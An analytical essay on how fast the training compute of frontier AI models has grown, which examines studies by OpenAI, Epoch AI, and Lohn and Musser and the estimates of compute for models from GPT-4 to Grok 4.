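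The team considered two readings of these figures. Either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or the large-scale models had split off from the rest in late 2015 and OpenAI had combined the two groups. On the second reading, the training compute of regular-scale models had grown at about the same rate before and after December 2017, doubling every 4.5 months and then every 4.2 months. The team preferred this reading because it seemed to predict developments after 2017 better, whereas Lyzhov had found that the single trend did not continue. They also thought companies had suddenly increased their budgets for a few flagship projects.

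### Possible causes of the slower growth, and doubts about it

Sevilla and colleagues suggested four causes: the chip shortage, difficult engineering, budget caps and unpublished models. They had some evidence for each, but it wasn't strong enough for them to choose between the four.

As evidence of a GPU shortage, "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" cited a survey in which GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price in 2021, and reports that Nvidia was struggling to supply its A100, then one of its best chips. Large runs also pose an engineering problem, because a mistake is often too expensive to correct. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, but decided it could not afford to train the model again.

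As an example of a limited budget, they cited the $500 million in cloud credits that OpenAI had reportedly received from Microsoft. They argued that if this had to pay for many experiments, it could limit the size of any one run. However, it was about a hundred times the estimated cost of GPT-3's final run, so OpenAI could have afforded a much larger one. Like compute, costs grew more slowly for large-scale systems. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, the cost of the final run rose by about 3.1x per year for all systems between 2009 and 2022, but by only 1.6x for large-scale ones. This would fit a budget cap, although the result for large-scale systems comes from very few models.

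OpenAI left GPT-4 unpublished for seven months after training it, but this was after the study's data ended, so it cannot explain a slowdown that began in 2017.

The slowdown may also be noise, as Sevilla and colleagues wrote. They were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models", and named 13 models, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go in either group. When they lowered the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54, the large-scale group grew from 20 models to 32, while its growth rate fell only from 2.2x to 2.0x per year. The exact cut-off therefore has little effect on the growth rate. But the AlphaGo systems stayed in the group each time, so this test does not address the most serious doubt.

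The choice of models may also have lowered the measured growth rates. The team thought they had included too many large, recent models, and that adding more papers with few citations would shorten the doubling time for recent years. On the Epoch website, Sevilla and colleagues call the division into three eras one of the paper's "more speculative contributions".

### Lohn and Musser's forecast

A month before the three-eras study came out, Lohn and Musser forecast that growth would slow. They started from OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and argued that high costs, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors would end the trend within two to three years.

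To show how fast costs would rise, they compared the largest training run on the trend line with famous scientific projects. By October 2022 it would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson. By October 2024 it would cost more than $450 billion. That was about 2.2% of US GDP when they wrote, the same share that the Apollo programme had used each year. Cheaper chips would not help much, because the price of a computation had hardly fallen since 2017 and much of the extra speed of Nvidia's newest chips came from less precise arithmetic, which was close to its limits.

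Lohn and Musser made a rough estimate of the chip supply. About 123 million GPUs of all kinds shipped in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's 15% share comes to 75 million a year. Data centres accounted for 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that they also received 37% of its chips, or 28 million. Nvidia had about 80% of the data-centre market, which implies a total of 35 million data-centre chips a year from all makers. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of these chips in the world's data centres for three years.

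They knew that 35 million was too high, because data-centre chips cost more than ordinary ones and so make up a smaller share of units than of revenue. But an error in the estimated chip supply hardly changes the date of the limit. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, compute grows tenfold in about 11 months, so even ten times as many chips would postpone the limit by only about a year.

The third obstacle was communication between GPUs. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model from Nvidia and Microsoft with 530 billion parameters, was so large that each copy had to be spread over 280 GPUs, which constantly exchanged results. Lohn and Musser thought managing this traffic was arguably the main barrier to larger models. They also saw signs that growth was already slowing. Nvidia had calculated that a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days to train. Even if such a model had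 come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend line.

The trend did break, as predicted. Had it continued, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2025. The largest known training run in a research overview by Epoch AI is about a thousand times smaller. It produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

But growth remained fast. The same Epoch AI overview gives about 5x per year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% CI: 4x to 6x), at least as fast as the growth of all milestone models in the decade before. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on ever larger runs, and they advised governments to invest in talent rather than try to outspend rivals on compute. The advice may have been good for other reasons, but they based it on a slowdown that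 did not happen. They had shown that compute could not keep growing elevenfold a year, which did not rule out growth of 4x or 5x.

Costs also rose much more slowly than on Lohn and Musser's trend line. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by 2.4x per year since 2016 (95% CI: 2.0x to 3.1x). Lohn and Musser priced Nvidia's trillion-parameter run at $19 million. If costs rose by 2.4x per year from that figure, the largest run would not cost as much as the GDP of the United States until the late 2030s, more than ten years later than they had projected. Still, Fortune (2024) reported that Lennart Heim, a co-author of the three-eras study, had warned in 2023 that the hardware for one new model could in theory cost more than an entire GDP.

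Lohn and Musser also estimated the compute needed to train GPT-4. They assumed that it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated a minimum of 450,000 petaflop/s-days, at a cost of about $200 million. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is about half that, 230,000 petaflop/s-days. Lohn and Musser suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months after their report came out.

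## 2023 and 2024: the first tests for a change in the growth rate

In December 2023, almost two years after he and Musser predicted that growth would slow, Lohn reported in *Scaling AI* that it had. He used Epoch's data as of 7 November 2023 and kept only the models with at least 10% as much training compute as the previous record holder. On a logarithmic chart, a line that bends once, from steep to flatter, fitted these models far better than a straight line.

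A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. Lohn therefore compared the two using standard scores that penalise each extra number. He used the Akaike Information Criterion to estimate a one in fifty million chance that the straight line is the better description. The bent line also scored better by 32 on the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), where a difference of 5 to 10 counts as strong evidence.

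Epoch AI's later account of Lohn's result dates the slowdown to around 2017. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Either way, the slowdown came well before ChatGPT. Lohn's data covered less than a year of releases after ChatGPT's launch, too little to show whether growth changed again in late 2022.

His rule for choosing models also made a bend more likely. If AlphaGo Zero was in his data at Carey's estimate of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, any later model needed at least a tenth of that, 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, to qualify. In a later data table from Epoch AI, no language or vision model reaches that level until Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019, almost two years after AlphaGo Zero. The line would then climb to AlphaGo Zero, an extreme outlier, and continue through the few later models large enough to qualify.

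Lohn also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's releases, which were about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 to GPT-3 and 1,000 to GPT-4. On Epoch's estimates, compute grew at an annual rate of roughly 700x over the first gap, 50x over the second and 4.4x over the third. That is a sharp slowdown for one company, but GPT-1 started far below the frontier, with about 1/480 of the compute of an image-recognition model released a month earlier. OpenAI could scale up very quickly until it caught up with the largest models, and after that it could grow only as fast as the frontier itself.

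### Why growth at the top might have slowed

Lohn thought the likely cause was diminishing returns. He assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million and used OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems to estimate that a $10 million model would solve 64% of them, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model 91%. People who adapted GPT-4 for programming had already reached 94.4% on the full benchmark, so finding better ways to use a model looked like a better investment than training a larger one.

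Lohn also found that users preferred small models. In July 2023 the two most popular language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had 110 million and 561 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 174.6 billion. He noted that the most capable models were proprietary, so the site's download counts may leave out the users who most needed capable models.

Diminishing returns do not explain the timing very well. On the kind of curve Lohn used, each tenfold increase in compute yields a smaller improvement than the one before, and this was just as true in the years when compute grew fastest.

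Epoch AI later tentatively offered a different explanation. Until about 2018, AI experiments were small relative to the computing power available. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by using small but rapidly expanding clusters of chips. Training runs beyond roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to arrange.

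If growth slowed because companies had used up a stock of idle computing power, the growth rate would fall once and then settle at a new level. If it slowed because larger models were no longer worth their cost, the rate should have kept falling as costs rose. Lohn expected companies to become more reluctant to spend, and thought it plausible that OpenAI was not training a GPT-5. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which fits the first explanation better.

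### The origin of "4-5x per year"

Five months after Lohn's report, Epoch published a broader analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024), which is the source of that often-quoted rate. Sevilla and Roldán had 333 estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study of three eras, and fitted trends to several overlapping groups.

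| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x | 2.7x to 3.8x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x | 5.9x to 8.0x |
| Frontier models (top 10) | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
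| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

(The text of the study calls all of these 90% intervals, but its summary table labels those for the top language models and for Meta as 80%. If the table is right, the 90% intervals for these two groups are wider.)

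The 4-5x figure is a rounded summary of the central estimates, not a confidence interval. For the top language models, the group closest to today's leading systems, the interval runs from about 3x to 7x. The groups also share many models. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the large language model that Google released in December 2023, are both notable models, frontier models, top language models and top models of their companies. An error in the compute estimate for either model therefore affects several fits at once, so the agreement between the fits is weaker confirmation than it looks.

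By 7 June 2024, the headline growth rate for training compute on Epoch AI's online dashboard *Machine Learning Trends* was 4-5x per year. Its successor, *Trends in AI*, gives a single rate of 5x per year since 2020 for frontier language models.

The rates for notable and frontier models reached this range from opposite directions. Up to June 2020, training compute for notable models had grown by 3.2x per year. Adding the next four years raised the rate for the whole period to 4.1x, so growth must have been faster after mid-2020. For frontier models, the same four years lowered the rate from 6.9x to 5.3x. Whether growth appeared to have sped up or slowed down therefore depended on which group of models was measured.

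The increase for notable models may partly reflect which models Epoch included. Its data table has dozens of small language models from 2017 to 2019 that academic groups trained on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, many using less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. These models lower the average for those years, so if fewer of them qualify as notable in later years, the average rises even when no developer scales up faster.

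The high rate for notable language models is probably also due to the trend's start date. Epoch started the trend in June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, because it had only 21 estimates for earlier language models. Language models were then mostly small compared with the largest AI systems, and their training compute grew by 9.5x per year as they caught up. Growth among the ten largest slowed to about 5x per year around mid-2020 (90% CI: April 2019 to December 2021), close to the release of GPT-3.

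Using the old definition of large-scale models, Epoch's study found growth of 3.7x per year (90% CI: 3.4x to 4.0x), whereas the 2022 study had found 2.3x. The 3.7x covers 2010 to May 2024 and the 2.3x covers only 2016 to 2022, so the difference does not show that growth accelerated. If compute for these models had grown by 7.2x per year until the start of 2016 and by 2.3x per year ever since, with no change in 2022, the average over the whole period would still be 3.7x.

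### The companies that had to respond to ChatGPT

If ChatGPT led companies to scale up faster, the effect might show in a single company's models before the whole field. For each of the three companies, Epoch AI looked at models that had ranked among the company's ten largest. It counted Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind as one company throughout, although Brain and DeepMind merged only in April 2023. It left out Anthropic, a newer company with too few models to show a trend.

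Google is the most interesting case because OpenAI had just overtaken it in public attention. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra, released 20 months later, used 5 × 10²⁵. That is a 20-fold increase, or 6.0x per year, near the upper end of the interval for Google's long-run growth (3.8x to 6.1x).

Epoch checked whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration and found no decisive evidence. The best-scoring fit for Google had a break in January 2018, long before ChatGPT, but even that break made predictions slightly worse for models Epoch had left out of the fit. Google's growth appeared to speed up or slow down depending on the details of the calculation.

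The study gives only long-run rates for OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's interval, 2.5x to 10.2x, is so wide that its growth rate could have doubled or halved without being detected.

### Straight, bent and broken lines

To look for a change in the field as a whole, Epoch fitted four shapes to each group of models:

- A straight line on a logarithmic chart.
- A bent line, which changes slope once but has no gap.
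- A broken line, which changes slope and also jumps up or down at the same date.
- A hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

For the bent and broken lines, Epoch tried many dates and kept the one with the best BIC score among those with at least ten models on each side. It bootstrapped each fit with 1,000 resamples. It also used cross-validation, fitting the line to nine tenths of the models and predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this ten times so that each model was predicted once.

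The table compares the bent and broken lines with a straight one. A negative BIC difference means the more complicated line is better even after the penalty for its extra parameters. The frontier models here exclude the AlphaGo outliers.

| Group | Shape | BIC difference | Share of resamples in which it beat the straight line | Best date | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Bent | +6.2 | 42% | December 2018 | 5.6x |
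| Notable models | Broken | +9.5 | 46% | December 2018 | 4.6x |
| Frontier models | Bent | −20.9 | 100% | January 2018 | 4.2x |
| Frontier models | Broken | −19.2 | 100% | August 2018 | 4.8x |
| Notable language models | Bent | +10.5 | 23% | September 2019 | 6.5x |
| Notable language models | Broken | +12.1 | 35% | November 2022 | 71x |
| Top 10 language models | Bent | −14.9 | 98% | June 2020 | 5.0x |
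| Top 10 language models | Broken | −15.5 | 98% | June 2020 | 6.7x |

The clearest result is a slowdown in the growth of training compute among frontier models around 2018. It agrees with Lohn's finding and remains when the data exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, so those two systems cannot be its only cause. Epoch dated the slowdown to between October 2016 and August 2019.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. Growth after the bend is 4.2x per year, but the broken line gives 4.8x (90% CI: 3.8x to 6.0x). The broken line's score is worse by only 1.7, and Lohn's scale treats a difference of less than 2 as insignificant. The bend also barely improves predictions for models left out of the fit. It lowers the cross-validation error from 0.53 to 0.51, while the broken line raises it to 0.54.

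The growth rate for the top language models also depends on the choice of line. Epoch's summary uses the bent line, which gives 5.0x, but the broken line scores slightly better and gives 6.7x (90% CI: 3.5x to 9.3x). Epoch preferred 5x but acknowledged that the data were also consistent with up to 7x.

With the AlphaGo outliers included, Epoch gets its rate of 3.3x per year by fitting a bent line. In Epoch's table of scores, a broken line fits better by 6 and gives a higher growth rate after the break, 4.35x per year (90% CI: 3.7x to 5.3x).

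For all notable models together, the tests are inconclusive. The straight line has the best BIC score, but a chi-squared test favours a change in slope (p = 0.01). That p-value is probably too low, because the program had first searched for the date at which a change fit the data best. In cross-validation all four shapes did about equally well, with the hyperbolic curve very slightly ahead. Epoch concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

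### A break in the month of ChatGPT

For all notable language models, a broken line fits best with its break in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But the evidence for a break is very weak, so this date doesn't show that ChatGPT changed the growth rate. A straight line has a better BIC score by 12 and also does better in cross-validation. The 90% interval for the break date runs from January 2018 to November 2023, most of the period the data cover.

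The data barely constrain the growth rate after the supposed break. The central estimate is 71x per year, with an interval from 3.9x to 9,773x. At 71x, compute would have grown about 600-fold in the 18 months to May 2024. Growth at the top of the field was far slower, with Google's increase from PaLM to Gemini Ultra only 20-fold over a slightly longer time. Because there are so few models after the break, the estimated slope depends mostly on when small and large models happened to come out.

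The tests on frontier models have a different weakness, which is that each shape allows only one break. The program placed it around 2018 because the slowdown then was large, so a smaller change in late 2022 could not have appeared as a second break. The tests therefore support a slowdown around 2018 but cannot show that growth was steady afterwards.

### The rate since February 2022

Only one growth rate in the study starts near ChatGPT's launch. Training compute for notable models grew 4.4x per year from February 2022, when the three-eras study's data ended, to May 2024. This central estimate is the same as the three-eras study's rate for 2010 to 2022, and Epoch AI took it as a sign that the trend had held.

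The 90% interval, 1.5x to 11.8x, is far too wide to support that conclusion on its own. Its lower end is about the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for 1952 to 2010, before deep learning took off. Its upper end is slightly above the 11.5x that OpenAI found for 2012 to 2017, the fastest growth on record. Over the 27 months, compute would have grown about 2.5-fold at the lower rate and 260-fold at the higher one.

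The interval is wide because the period is short and notable models vary greatly in size. Epoch's cross-validation error implies that a typical notable model lies about 1.8 OOM, or a factor of 65, above or below the trend line. The line rises by almost nine OOM over 14 years, so its slope is easy to see despite this scatter, but over 27 months it rises by only about 1.4 OOM, which is less than a typical model's distance from the line.

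More data would reduce the uncertainty in the slope only slowly. If new models keep appearing at the same pace, the uncertainty is inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power 1.5, because a longer period both contains more models and spreads them over more time. Distinguishing growth of 4x per year from 5x would require an interval about one-ninth as wide on the logarithmic scale, which would take about ten years of data.

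The period also starts nine months before ChatGPT's launch, so even a precise rate for these 27 months would mix growth from before and after the launch. Starting in December 2022 would exclude the earlier months, but it would leave only 18 months of data and make the interval even wider.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim review by 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out the same month and was more cautious. It put growth at 4x per year since the early 2010s and said there was "insufficient data" to tell whether the trend was changing over a period as short as the 2020s.

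### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

In its last check, Epoch projected compute forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at growth rates of 4x and 5x per year. GPT-3 came out 2.8 years before GPT-4 and 3.5 years before Gemini Ultra.

At 4x per year: 3.14 × 10²³ × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and 3.14 × 10²³ × 4^3.5 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra

At 5x per year: 3.14 × 10²³ × 5^2.8 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and 3.14 × 10²³ × 5^3.5 ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra

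Epoch's own estimates are 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, each between the two projections for that model. Lohn had reached a similar figure for GPT-4 from the price of chips. At the prices Amazon charged for Nvidia's A100 chips, the $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent would buy 24 to 69 million chip-hours, enough for 1.4 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both projections for GPT-4 fall within that range.

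This success rules out some of the rates from earlier studies. At OpenAI's rate of 11.5x per year, Gemini Ultra would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 30 times Epoch's estimate. At the 2.3x per year that Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale models, it would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the estimate. Growth after GPT-3 was clearly slower than in the years OpenAI measured and probably faster than the trend for the largest models up to 2022.

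The *International Scientific Report* put the error in training compute estimates for undisclosed models such as GPT-4 at up to a factor of five. If the same applies to Gemini Ultra, its estimate would fit any constant growth rate between about 2.7x and 6.7x per year, which makes it a weak test of whether the rate changed.

Epoch AI had derived the rates of 4x and 5x from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so this was not a true forecast either. Epoch therefore also considered what someone could have predicted in mid-2020 from earlier models alone. Notable models would have given a rate of 3.2x and a projection of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, and frontier models a rate of 6.9x and a projection of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch called this range reasonably consistent with the actual models. But its two ends differ by a factor of 15, and the higher one, which is based on frontier models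 like Gemini Ultra, is more than five times too high.

The measured growth rate also depends on starting from GPT-3, which came after the stall in the largest training runs. Starting from AlphaGo Zero gives growth of only 2.4x per year to GPT-4.

Finally, a projection between two models doesn't show how growth varied between them. PaLM came out a little over halfway between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4x per year from GPT-3 would have required 1.6 times as much compute as PaLM used, and growth of 5x would have required 2.5 times as much. Compute grew by 3.1x per year from GPT-3 to PaLM and by 6.0x per year from PaLM to Gemini Ultra. On these figures, the growth rate nearly doubled in 2022, while the average over the whole period was between 4x and 5x. However, the 6.0x rate depends on the estimate of Gemini Ultra's compute. If that estimate is off by a factor of five in either direction,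 the rate could be anywhere from 2.3x to 16x.

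## 2023 to 2025: the largest known training runs

Among models with a numerical estimate, Gemini Ultra held the training compute record for 14 months, until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute. The table lists the models that set the record or came near it after ChatGPT's launch. Models are dated by release, although OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. GPT-5 is absent because it probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

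| Model | Developer | Release | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Other plausible values (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports of hardware and training time | 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements | 3 × 10²⁶ |
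| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | Announced April 2025, still in training that June | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and training data | Above 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3's resources, scaled up | 2.6 to 8.8 × 10²⁶ |

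The first six estimates come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column shows ranges consistent with other evidence, not confidence intervals. For Gemini Ultra, the range uses the factor of five that the *International Scientific Report* allowed for undisclosed models.

Epoch graded nine of the list's 33 entries "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". None of the high-precision entries is a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Only one estimate, for Inflection-2, is a total that the developer announced.

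### Inferring compute from hardware

Few developers disclose everything the hardware method needs. Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models lists the number of chips for 23% of them, the training time for 15% and the utilization for 2%.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

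25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A utilization of 33% reproduces Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and the usual range of 30 to 50% gives 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the leak is accurate, the figure is much less uncertain than the Speculative grade in Epoch's manual implies.

The same method gives a lower figure for Grok 3 than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Epoch's list. xAI trained the model at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, which had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so three months at 40% utilization would give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching Epoch's figure would take about four and a half months. Musk also said pre-training had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. Epoch estimates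 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2, so his claim also implies 3 × 10²⁶. The higher figure is still possible, since xAI was adding chips to Colossus and Musk's statement leaves out post-training.

Chip-hours alone are not enough to calculate a training run's total compute, because chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives the H100's advertised peaks as 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit ones. Both figures assume that the chip can skip multiplications by zero, which is rarely possible in training, so the peaks for training are half as high.

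Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would require 57% utilization with 16-bit numbers, which is above the usual range, or 29% with 8-bit numbers, which is just below it. Across both formats, the usual range gives 2.6 to 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which Transformer calls dubious. With 246 million H100-hours, that would require 57% utilization even with 8-bit numbers.

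Estimating a model's maximum training compute from the size of a single data centre can also give too low a figure. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters of chips, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

### Inferring compute from price

Anthropic has disclosed little beyond rough costs. Its comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, mostly because "a few tens" is vague.

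Epoch's cost estimate for Grok 4 cannot be used to check the model's training compute. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. xAI did not supply a price, and both calculations start from Epoch's own estimate of the hardware used, so they would agree even if that estimate were wrong.

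### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, leaving each one out of the data used to fit the curves. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% CI: 1.1x to 5.0x). For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. For Qwen-2.5 72B, another Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the actual figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

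An error of up to fivefold would put GPT-4.5's training compute between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even this range may be too narrow, because the largest model in the tests was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody has shown that the method works for larger runs.

Benchmark scores also depend on how efficiently a developer used its compute, so the method underestimates the compute of a large run that performs poorly. GPT-4.5 may have been such a run. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If companies' largest runs are also their least efficient, estimates from benchmarks will understate growth in the compute used for those runs.

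Epoch's later remarks on cost imply that GPT-4.5 used much more training compute than 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training. According to a note, the actual cost was probably slightly below Grok 4's, which was around $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million buys 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $400 million buys 4 × 10²⁶, while a run of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost only about $63 million.

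Epoch's database may once have had a higher estimate too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) cited two models above 10²⁶ FLOP from Epoch's data. The mid-2025 list also has two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic did not release Opus 4 until May. Epoch presumably lowered or withdrew its estimate for another model in between, and GPT-4.5 is an obvious candidate.

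### When there is even less to go on

Epoch estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4 by comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had probably taken 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It judged that Opus 4, a larger and newer model, had almost certainly taken more, and estimated a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The central estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore not based on any measurement of Opus 4 itself.

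Eight models on the list have no training compute estimate. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use extra computation to reason before they answer. Epoch did not apply the benchmark method to these two because their scores may relate differently to training compute. It included both because OpenAI had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of that size. It also included video generators such as OpenAI's Sora because users preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

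Epoch estimated Llama 4 Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its parameter count and training data, but called the figure preliminary because Meta was still training the model. In September 2025 Epoch wrote that Behemoth had used more than three times GPT-4's compute, which would be more than 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either Epoch had raised its estimate by then or the comparison was approximate.

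### How much of the record depends on xAI

Grok 3, the largest run on the list, used 22 times GPT-4's compute. Without xAI's models, the largest is Claude Opus 4, at seven times GPT-4's compute, but that estimate is speculative. Without speculative estimates as well, the largest is GPT-4.5, at three times GPT-4's compute and 1.3 times Gemini Ultra's. With both exclusions, the record hardly rose in the two years after GPT-4 came out.

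If OpenAI used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4.5, which is consistent with Epoch's remarks on cost, then two companies reached almost the same scale in the same month, and the jump in early 2025 would appear even without xAI. If OpenAI used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, xAI was far ahead of every other company whose compute Epoch could estimate.

xAI has told the public more about its hardware than its rivals have. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company states that it built Colossus in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92. Outside analysts give similar numbers. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips there, plus about 30,000 of the newer GB200s. They considered Colossus the largest fully operational single cluster, leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centres.

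But the size of the cluster shows only how much computing xAI could have done. Epoch finds xAI's public statements "often vague" about how long a run lasted and how many chips it used. xAI also advertises the scale of its computing, so it has a reason to make its training runs sound large.

The two Grok estimates are also hard to reconcile. Epoch estimated Grok 4's chip-hours from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Pre-training would then have taken half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.5 × 10²⁶, which is little more than half of Grok 3's listed total.

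A cut that large would be surprising. xAI may have meant equal chip time. In that case, reinforcement learning probably involved fewer operations, because chips do less arithmetic per second while a model is generating answers. Otherwise, Epoch's figure is probably too high for Grok 3 or too low for Grok 4. Calculations that use Grok 3 should be run with both 3 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

xAI did not necessarily have the most chips. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, more than twice as many as Colossus, but it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. He thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half of them for three months on one run.

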